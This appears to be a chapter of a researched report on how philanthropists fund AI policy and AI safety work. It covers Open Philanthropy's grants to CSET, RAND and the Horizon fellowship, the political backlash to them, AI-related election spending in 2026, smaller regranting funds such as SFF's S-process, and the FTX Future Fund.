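Open Philanthropy expected officials to face growing demands for action as AI improved, and thought the right action would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. It therefore cared more about officials having good advisers than about any particular law. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* also argued that national security officials too often equated technological superiority with security. A country can lead in AI and still suffer an accident, or enter an arms race in which each side is tempted to strike first. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, had made this case in a report that Open Philanthropy helped to publicise.

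CSET was set up to study emerging technologies in general, starting with AI and security. This breadth probably helped, because officials with no interest in arguments about human extinction still needed to know what China was building.

The choice of Jason Matheny as director mattered as much as the subject. He had run IARPA, the research organisation of the American intelligence agencies, and sat on a national commission on AI that Congress had created. He had also worked for years in global health, and Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. It checked his reputation in confidential conversations with people in defence, intelligence and policymaking. His founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science and Helen Toner, who had advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy.

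Open Philanthropy worried that it might be too early for CSET to give useful advice, and that CSET might prompt regulation before anyone knew what to regulate. It also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and five months later Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million.

CSET planned to assess technology in other countries, brief officials on practical options, and train people for policy jobs. One team studied how the United States could get the scientists and engineers it needed to lead in AI. Another project, CyberAI, examined how AI would change cybersecurity and how AI systems themselves could fail or be attacked. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $3 million for CyberAI in 2022, a small sum compared with Open Philanthropy's funding. Much of this work was useful to officials whatever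 they thought of AI risk, so CSET could build a reputation without first persuading them to worry about it.

### Following Matheny to RAND

Matheny led White House policy on technology and national security before becoming RAND's president in July 2022, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023). In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for him to spend at his discretion, citing his record at IARPA, CSET and the White House. It gave another $10.5 million in October 2023, which he divided among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research on technology and security, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Later gifts included $6 million that he assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology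 Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025.

| Recipient | Period | Recorded support from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019–2021 | $101.9 million in three grants |
| RAND | 2023–2025 | $32 million in six gifts |
| The fellowship that became Horizon | 2022–2023 | About $14.7 million |

A discretionary gift protects research from interference because the funder has no say over individual studies. But it also makes the funder's judgement of the institution's leader unusually important, and Open Philanthropy had now backed Matheny at two institutions.

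### Who pays a fellow, and who gives the orders

While hiring for CSET, Remco Zwetsloot met many people who understood AI but had never worked in policy. Employing them was risky, and he knew of few programmes that could train them. Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate one. It spent $2,869,940 on the first group, in 2022, and listed 15 fellows with their hosts. Five went to government offices, including Senator Martin Heinrich's, and ten went to think tanks and other non-profits, including CSET.

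The programme became the independent Horizon Institute for Public Service, with Zwetsloot as its director. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the process for the 2027 fellowship:

1. Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test.
2. It trains them part-time for about three months in how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers.
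3. Fellows decide which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare, and the offices decide whom to take.
4. Horizon pays the salary, which starts at $78,000 for junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks, and is $130,000 for ordinary fellows. The host directs and supervises all the work.
5. A fellowship lasts six or 12 months, and some fellows stay for a second term. Horizon says that more than 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government.

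In federal agencies, such arrangements usually rely on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and non-profits lend their employees to the government. The lender remains the employer and can pay the cost itself or have the government repay it. CSET's Ben Buchanan went to the White House under an agreement that the government would repay the cost.

| | A fellow whom a non-profit lends and pays for | Buchanan at the White House |
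|---|---|---|
| Who employs | The non-profit | Georgetown University |
| Who pays the salary | The non-profit | Georgetown |
| Who bears the cost | The non-profit's donors | The federal government, which repaid Georgetown monthly |
| Who supervises | The agency | Senior White House staff |

A donor to Horizon therefore has no authority over a fellow's work, and a fellow who hopes for a permanent job has good reason to please the host. The donor's influence comes earlier, when Horizon decides which specialists to offer and a busy office gets one for free. That office may then do more on AI or biotechnology than it would if it had to pay for the specialist.

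### What this work changed

Buchanan is the strongest connection to a major policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny brought him into the White House to help with AI policy. It also quoted the news site Semafor calling Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Buchanan said he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff.

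This is good evidence that someone from CSET shaped the controls, but much weaker evidence that CSET or its funder did. Buchanan was already an academic specialist in cybersecurity and statecraft when CSET hired him, and might have reached the White House anyway. The Examiner itself said that donors often choose people who already agree with them. It also noted that Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor, urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the controls. That shows Anthropic supported the policy, but by then the first controls were more than two years old.

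The controls were also in tension with the original case for CSET. Open Philanthropy had warned against the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority, and restricting China's chips was meant partly to protect an American lead. A longer lead could give American companies time to be careful, but it could also worsen the rivalry, one of the dangers CSET's founders had in mind.

Horizon's connection to export controls is weaker. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found two fellows whose published profiles mentioned work on the subject, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the agency that administers the controls. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, was hosting a Horizon fellow when he introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority for top chips. His office did not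 answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on it. Many national security specialists with no ties to effective altruism also wanted to limit chip exports, so these placements prove little about Horizon's influence.

RAND's part in Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, is better documented, although accounts of its extent differ. Section 4 of the order required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety test results to the government. Senator Ted Cruz described the competing accounts in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). RAND's spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that its staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. RAND also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which can be true even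 if his staff helped write it.

Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had given Congress that September. The match suggests that RAND influenced the order, but Alstott testified less than six weeks before the signing and may already have known what the order would say. RAND's own admission is better evidence that it contributed, though it doesn't show how much. Matheny made a larger claim at an internal meeting that October, when he told staff that RAND's analyses had informed both new export controls and the coming order. As RAND's head, he had some reason to stress its influence to his staff.

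Open Philanthropy's second gift to RAND came in the month the order was signed, probably too late to have paid for much of the drafting, though the April gift could have paid for some of it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Politico's charge and Horizon's reply

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Three senators leading work on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics told Politico that the network would focus Congress on long-term dangers rather than on rules that would restrain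 technology companies now.

Open Philanthropy listed the first fellows and their hosts by name, so Lazzaro's description of this influence as covert is too strong for that group. But outsiders couldn't count on finding such people in government records, because agencies don't have to report loaned staff to the federal personnel office.

Zwetsloot answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" and that he had run the project independently even while the funder was paying for everything. He also said Horizon took no policy positions, left the agenda to fellows and hosts, and would refuse money from anyone who wanted a specific policy outcome. He added that some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of those companies.

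These rules do little about who is selected, and a donor who believes that well-informed people will worry about AI does not need to instruct anyone. Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows span the ideological spectrum, and it has placed nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This balance is only partly reassuring, since Republicans and Democrats can share a view of AI. Some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI, which is better evidence that Horizon tolerates disagreement.

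Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a different complaint to the Examiner, that the AI industry was inserting its own staff into Congress to write the rules for their field. Open Philanthropy had links to the industry, including a $30 million commitment to OpenAI in 2017. But "the industry" poorly describes a foundation-funded programme, and the critics' two complaints are in tension. A system of licences for powerful AI, which the leaders of Blumenthal's Senate panel had proposed, would burden the biggest companies but might also keep out smaller rivals, so whether it served the biggest companies would depend on how Congress wrote it.

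Other rich donors had used the same methods. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, described how Eric Schmidt's philanthropic group had indirectly paid the chief of staff of the White House science office. The largest technology companies had far more money for ordinary lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on it in 2022, according to Lazzaro, which was more than CSET's five-year founding grant.

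Zwetsloot conceded that fellowships like his programme's were too small to meet the government's needs, and said the government should employ such experts permanently.

### How the charge reached the White House

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the complaint partisan. In mid-2024 he asked four federal agencies whether outside groups were paying staff to carry out Biden's order, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. He argued that large AI companies were shaping policy from inside the government to hold back competitors. His question about who pays temporary officials was fair, but his later letter to RAND wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and some of it had gone to OpenAI, not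 the other way round.

That November Cruz also asked the Justice Department to look into the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit with roots at Oxford that Open Philanthropy had supported. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) accused the centre of lobbying federal lawmakers and officials and co-hosting a policy conference in San Francisco. FedScoop reported that his letter asked whether the centre had registered under the law that requires certain foreign organisations to disclose their political activities.

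By October 2025, the critics were running AI policy. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit a company they are supposed to restrain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, argued that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had been allies of the left and were angry at losing influence (Fortune, 2025).

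The following month Sacks widened the accusation to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) traced the phrase to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement. Weiss-Blatt estimated that donors including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. Sacks called this "propaganda money" and blamed it for American distrust of AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

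Weiss-Blatt's total includes money for studying the risk as well as for publicity. The poll shows a difference between two countries but not its cause. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If he is right, a campaign about extinction is an unlikely source of their distrust. Weiss-Blatt's claim that a few donors pay for many of the groups is better supported, though hundreds of groups can share a funder without taking orders from it. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of AI and also believed in AI's benefits.

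In March 2026 Sacks repeated the charge against Anthropic on a podcast. According to the conservative outlet MRC Free Speech America (2026), he said the company wanted to make AI developers get Washington's permission to release models, but conceded that its motive might be ideology more than a wish to block competitors. The concession matters because someone who sincerely fears AI might support the same law as someone who wants to shut out rivals.

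### The election money of 2026

American law bars charitable foundations such as Good Ventures from spending on candidates. The election contest over AI was therefore mainly between super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its largest donors. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose that group.

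Public First's clearest link to effective altruism is Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy before he co-founded Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) found from campaign records that he gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections. The gift could still help campaigns if it frees other donors to pay for them. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the government regulates it, so counting its gift with the grants to CSET or Horizon would be misleading.

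The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, more than two-fifths of it on the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, slightly more in total than the $21.3 million in Sledge's analysis. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

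Both sides' spending was less successful in November. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, where money rarely changes the result. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Stan cites a Fortune tally showing that, in the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. That may have had more to do with their party than with AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

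## Smaller funds and how they divide money

Open Philanthropy could give CSET $55 million because Georgetown University had the staff to manage it. Large funders find it harder to give a researcher $25,000 to try out an idea, because a small application can take almost as long to check as a big one. Manifund counted 226 AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. Several smaller funds make the grants that a funder that large finds too small, too urgent or unconvincing.

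### Speed, small grants and second opinions

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It has made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Applicants who can't get money in time may start a PhD or take a more secure job instead, so how quickly the fund decides can matter as much as how much it gives.

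LTFF relied largely on part-time grantmakers whose main work was running organisations or doing research. Its team also runs the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says the team was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of public communication. The fund chose this example itself, but it shows why applicants whom the largest funder would turn down benefit from a second opinion.

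The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) hires staff and buys equipment for university groups, which may have money but still wait months for their administrations to do so. It also acts as a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives grants for projects with no charitable status of their own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) won't support an individual researcher who lacks a fiscal sponsor. In 2025 SFF recommended $141,000 for BERI's work with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and another $1.1 million for two groups that received their money through BERI.

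Longview Philanthropy and Manifund differ most in what they make public. Longview, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises rich donors. It has a public fund for small donors, but *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that people giving over $100,000 can use private funds whose reports go only to them. This lets Longview support confidential or riskier projects, but outsiders cannot judge the results. Manifund, founded in 2023, lists its grants on a public website and can pay them within days.

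| Fund | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Average grant | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview | $60 million | $350 million | Not stated | Donors, on Longview's advice |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million | About $390,000 | A funder, through a panel and an algorithm |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | About $26,000 | Individual regrantors |
| LTFF | $3 million | Closing | About $42,000 since 2017 | A committee |
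| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | Not stated | Several funders, through SFF's algorithm |

The yearly figures come from Manifund, and most are rough. Longview's, for example, is a half-year estimate doubled. LTFF had not published a report on its payments for a long time. SFF's $35 million includes $9.7 million of matching pledges, which grantees receive only if other donors also give. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86% of that year's money went to AI. Some of the money expected at Lightcone Commons comes from LTFF, so adding the rows would count it twice. Even if the figures are taken at face value, the four funds active in 2025 gave about a quarter as much as Coefficient Giving.

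### The S-process, step by step

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has allocated money through the S-process, short for "simulation process", since 2019. The first round distributed $2 million. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists about $111 million in total through 2024, and the 2025 round added $34.9 million. Jaan Tallinn has supplied most of the money.

A panel of advisers, called recommenders, studies the applications in each round. For each applicant, a recommender enters a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve slopes down because an applicant usually has a better use for its first $10,000 than for its tenth $10,000.

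The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says its software uses these curves to allocate money in turns, rather than averaging them. On each turn, a recommender gives a small sum to the applicant where they think the next dollar would do the most good. Because that applicant now has more money, every recommender places less value on its next dollar. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders to determine how much money each one directs. The recommenders then discuss their disagreements and revise their numbers, and the funders can adjust the final amounts.

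In this invented example, a funder with $100,000 equally trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben. The applicants are a laboratory, a training course and a maker of explanatory videos. Each step is $10,000, much larger than the real software would use.

| Invented values | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 100 for the first $10,000, then 10 less each time | 65, then 10 less each time |
| Course | 85, then 20 less each time | 30, then 10 less each time |
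| Videos | 0 | 90, then 20 less each time |

The values fall whenever an applicant receives money, whoever directed it. Ana goes first.

| Round | Ana gives $10,000 to | Ben gives $10,000 to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory (worth 100 to her) | Videos (worth 90 to him) |
| 2 | Laboratory (90) | Videos (70) |
| 3 | Course (85) | Videos (50) |
| 4 | Laboratory (80) | Laboratory (35) |
| 5 | Course (65) | Videos (30) |

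In round 4, Ben's value for the videos has dropped to 30, so he gives to the laboratory instead. The laboratory and the video maker end with $40,000 each and the course with $20,000. Ana could not have directed more money by doubling all her numbers, because she would still have had five turns.

The same opinions lead to quite different grants under different methods of dividing money. This comparison assumes that a committee averages its members' values and that a regrantor spends the whole $100,000 alone.

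| Method | Laboratory | Course | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-process | $40,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Committee of Ana and Ben | $60,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Ana as sole regrantor | $70,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Ben as sole regrantor | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

Both recommenders like the laboratory, yet it gets less from the S-process than either would have given it alone. The video maker does well because one recommender is enthusiastic, even though the other thinks the project is worthless. SFF designed the process to favour projects that excite at least one recommender over those that everyone finds acceptable.

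The actual grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) show this effect. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) divides that year's 12 recommenders into a main track of six and two smaller tracks for freedom and fairness. MIRI was recommended $1,607,000, of which the three Freedom Track recommenders supplied $1,561,000. The biotechnology company Ovelle Bio was recommended $667,000, although its entry carries two asterisks, which mean that two recommenders publicly disowned the grant.

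SFF also gives some weight to consensus. By 2024 it had added a simulated recommender that averages all the recommenders' curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). In 2025 the simulated recommender directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. It accounted for most of the $919,000 recommended for the safety research group FAR.AI and gave MIRI nothing.

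A funder's choice of whom to trust can matter more than the procedure for dividing money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had expected its Freedom and Fairness Tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each in 2025. The Freedom Track directed $13.99 million and the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million. Jaan Tallinn was the only funder, so his confidence in particular recommenders probably explains much of the difference.

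SFF can also calculate how it would have divided a larger budget, because the curves continue past the money available. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that METR, which tests AI models, would have received another $220,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, or another $1.21 million if it had been $15 million larger. Other donors can use these figures without repeating the panel's work.

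### How each method goes wrong

A recommender can exploit the turn-taking. Suppose Ana guesses that Ben will help the laboratory and lowers her opening value for it from 100 to 50. The laboratory still gets $40,000, but Ben now directs half of it. This frees one of Ana's turns for the course, whose funding rises to $30,000, while funding for the videos falls to $30,000. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, discussed this kind of gaming in a 2026 conversation with Manifund's founder, Austin Chen. His remedy is for the funder to decide last, after seeing how the recommenders have reasoned, though this works only if the funder has time to read their reasoning.

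Applicants have an incentive to ask for more than they need. If the video maker persuades Ben that it could use much more money, so that the value he gives it falls by 10 each time instead of 20, it gets $50,000. The extra $10,000 comes from the course, although nobody's opinion of the course has changed. Ben no longer spends a turn on the laboratory, so Ana spends one more there.

A more serious danger is that a single mistaken recommender can get a harmful project funded. If ten recommenders each had a 10% chance of wrongly favoring it, and made their mistakes independently, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. The others could argue against the grant or disown it, but they couldn't block it. This matters more in AI safety than in many fields, because a project meant to reduce risk may speed up AI or provoke a backlash.

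A round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes six to eight months, so SFF lets trusted individuals approve quick "speculation grants", most of which arrive within a month. SFF later deducts these from the amount the panel recommends. If the quick grant was larger, the applicant keeps the difference. In 2025, for example, the Center for AI Safety had already received $433,911 when the panel recommended $289,000. SFF also uses speculation grants to filter applications. More than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one, so the people who approve these grants have considerable influence over what the panel sees.

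In 2026 SFF stopped making speculation grants to advocacy organisations. Habryka, who was planning a rival platform at the time, told Chen that about 25 groups had been expecting the money. He guessed that the delayed grants totalled between $3 million and $10 million. The episode shows that administrators can override a system designed to leave decisions to recommenders. Chen, who had applied to SFF, called its application the most complicated he had seen.

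A committee has the opposite weakness to the S-process. It can stop one member's bad idea, but it may also dilute a good one that only that member understands, as happened to the videos in the example. Its reasons can also be hard for outsiders to see. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a departing chair thought the wider community had fairly little insight into how LTFF worked. An earlier questioner, in *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, listed people who wrote interesting comments about AI safety on LessWrong and asked why LTFF's choices were so different. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $258,000 for the research of John Wentworth, one of the people on that list.

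When one regrantor decides alone, an applicant's chances depend on meeting the right person. A video maker who knows only Ana gets nothing, even if Ben would have liked the project. Deciding alone saves time but removes a check on favouritism and error. When Manifund launched its programme, a commenter on *Announcing Manifund Regrants* suggested that regrantors might not spend their budgets because finding good applicants is hard work. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, which means many people on the platform were finding something to fund.

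### LTFF closes and Lightcone Commons opens

In August 2026 LTFF's managers announced that they were stepping down and closing the fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons. Other funders had begun making the kind of grants that few offered in 2017, and the managers had other work they considered more valuable. The fund's lead had also found that the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to policy, were often legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hosted the fund. LTFF's managers could disagree with Coefficient Giving about what to fund, but they had to work within the Centre's tolerance for risk.

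They kept about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and gave about $900,000 to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has full-time staff and expects most grants to be below $150,000. Its founders expect a great deal of new money for AI safety and too few organisations able to use it. They argue that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens.

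Much of LTFF's remaining money was to go through Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had just launched. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a version of the S-process open to many funders. Besides Tallinn's conditional $10 million, Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and LTFF and the ARM Fund about $2 million each. Habryka aimed for a round every three months and dropped SFF's requirement that applicants first get a speculation grant. He also let recommenders, whom he calls evaluators, specialise instead of reviewing every application.

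Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to the amount each is giving away. If Tallinn had $10 million to give, Moskovitz had $5 million, and both wanted a project to get its full $90,000, Tallinn would pay $60,000 and Moskovitz $30,000. If Moskovitz thought the project should get only $60,000, they would split that amount, with Tallinn paying $40,000 and Moskovitz $20,000, and Tallinn would also pay the remaining $30,000. This discourages each funder from waiting for the other to pay, though a funder could still hide an interest in a project.

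Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%. Paying evaluators this way rewards them for winning funders' trust, which is not quite the same as choosing good grants. A funder must decide whom to trust within weeks, but it may take years to find out whether a grant made AI safer.

### How independent are these funds?

The funds share some of the same donors. Tallinn pays for SFF and is the largest prospective funder of Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, planned to join him in funding the platform's first round. SFF recommended $564,000 of Tallinn's money for LTFF in the second half of 2023, and $1.3 million for Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure in 2025. If Tallinn and Moskovitz both withdrew, several funds that appear separate would shrink at the same time.

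The funds also share people. Habryka was an LTFF manager before he founded Lightcone Commons, where he is also an evaluator. Caleb Parikh led LTFF, runs the ARM Fund, evaluates for Lightcone Commons and advises the Transformative AI Fund. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, were SFF recommenders in 2025 and then signed up as evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Mowshowitz reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that SFF's core process had barely changed since his first round in 2021.

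Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and they don't always decide who gets the money. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, both sat on SFF's main track in the round that recommended $1.6 million for MIRI. But only $46,000 of that came from the main track. The rest came from other recommenders, though they may well have known and respected the two men.

Lightcone waived its fees on LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on the closing announcement approved, but said that bias in who receives the grants mattered more than fees, since many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing. Lightcone Commons imported most of LTFF's applications, so applicants didn't have to write them again, but some would face the same judges. They would still gain from the new evaluators, because nobody at Lightcone Commons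 can veto a grant that someone else wants to make.

These funds give a large organisation little independence from its main funder unless their grants are big enough to replace that funder's. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among FAR.AI's main supporters for 2025. SFF recommended $919,000 that year, about 3% of the total, and $719,000 of that was a matching pledge. But someone who needs $40,000 and has just been rejected by Coefficient Giving only has to convince one regrantor at Manifund.

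## The FTX Future Fund, from launch to collapse

The FTX Future Fund tried regranting a year before Manifund existed, and on a much larger scale. In 2022 it gave more than 100 people their own budgets for making grants, and said it might give away as much as $1 billion in its first year. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than nine months after the fund opened.

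### Bankman-Fried and earning to give

About ten years before the collapse, Bankman-Fried, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told MacAskill over lunch that he wanted to work on animal welfare. MacAskill suggested that he might do more good by earning a great deal and giving most of it away, according to a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted. Effective altruists call this earning to give. The argument is that a charity can usually find someone else to fill a job, while a rich donor can pay for several jobs that would not otherwise exist.

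Bankman-Fried became a trader. In November 2017 he and Tara Mac Aulay of the Centre for Effective Altruism founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, after receiving money from Jaan Tallinn and the investor Luke Ding, according to the online biography *Sam Bankman Fried*. Alameda at first required its staff to donate at least half their salaries, but relaxed the rule to attract more people. He then founded FTX, where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. FTX gave 1% of its fees to its charitable arm, the FTX Foundation. By February 2022 Bankman-Fried had given away between $50 million and $100 million, according to the EA Forum, and said he would eventually give most of his fortune to longtermist causes.

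One 2022 estimate put Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion (Gamboa, 2022), so $1 billion a year looked affordable. About six months before the collapse, he also signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *This Is Effective Altruism?*, 2023). But he had not set up an endowment, which would have kept money for future grants separate from his businesses. In October 2022 he told The New York Times that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he didn't have enough ready cash. Much of his wealth was tied up in FTX, Alameda and their investments, which included shares in Anthropic. The fund's promises therefore depended on his companies staying in business.

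### The plan

The FTX Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022. Nick Beckstead, previously at Open Philanthropy, ran it with Leopold Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan, and Avital Balwit had joined by June. The fund announced in its launch post that it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and, in principle, up to $1 billion. Its areas of interest included safe AI, pandemics, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. Bankman-Fried made the longtermist case on Twitter, writing that trillions of people could live great lives if the present generation left a better world behind.

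The FTX Future Fund team published 38 project ideas, from sterilising pathogens to founding a university, and particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), it set no limit on how much applicants could request and promised not to micromanage their work.

Nobody independent of Bankman-Fried's businesses supervised the foundation. Its board was Caroline Ellison, who headed Alameda, and two FTX executives, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. All three were also major donors to it. University administrators had trouble finding out basic facts about the foundation. One wrote under the launch post that the University of California, Irvine, had been unable to confirm that it was a tax-exempt charity. Such problems are common with new funders and are not a sign of fraud, but this one shows how little outsiders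 knew about an organisation offering such large sums.

### The regrantors

Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) explained in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. The fund first invited 21 people to the program, then expanded the group to more than 100 in April. Most details of what happened next come from the fund's June 2022 update.

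Each regrantor had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and the team set aside more than $100 million in total for a trial lasting until the autumn. Regrantors recommended promising people and projects to the staff, who checked each recommendation mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the amount and quality of their grantmaking, and paid more if it later supported the same project itself. At least 50 other people could recommend grants but had no budget.

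In one case the staff approved a $175,000 grant in less than 24 hours. A regrantor had read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student who had to answer a job offer from a law firm. The quick decision let him work on biosecurity policy instead.

By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, though more than half of the regrantors had not made any. The team was more enthusiastic about regranting than about any other method it had tried. It said it would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, and that each dollar granted took less than half as much staff time as in the open call. It estimated that it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. If so, regrantors helped mainly by finding projects, and only occasionally by backing ones the staff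 would have rejected. None of this measured whether the projects did any good, and the team marked several of its verdicts "too early to tell".

The fund didn't publish the regrantors' names. Some readers of the update defended this, arguing that applicants would otherwise flatter regrantors and tailor proposals to their tastes. Others worried that secrecy favoured people who already knew regrantors. The open call partly made up for this, since anyone could apply.

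### The open call

The open call lasted three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications. That was over 400 for each of the four original team members, though outside advisers helped. The team decided on most applications within about two weeks and needed longer for about 12%. It funded 69 projects, or 4% of applications.

The team had hoped to attract technology founders who had read books like *The Precipice* but had no connection to the movement. Few applied. Most of the good proposals came from effective altruists or people already working in the fund's areas of interest. Some applicants responded to the invitation to think big by asking for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, but the team wanted projects that would start small and grow if they succeeded. The team found the exercise slow and distracting, and had no plans to repeat it in the next few months.

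One reader objected that three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job and no ties to the movement to devise a fundable project. Another followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter but had not heard of the fund until mid-April, after the deadline. The disappointing response is therefore weak evidence about how many outside founders the fund could have attracted with more time and better publicity.

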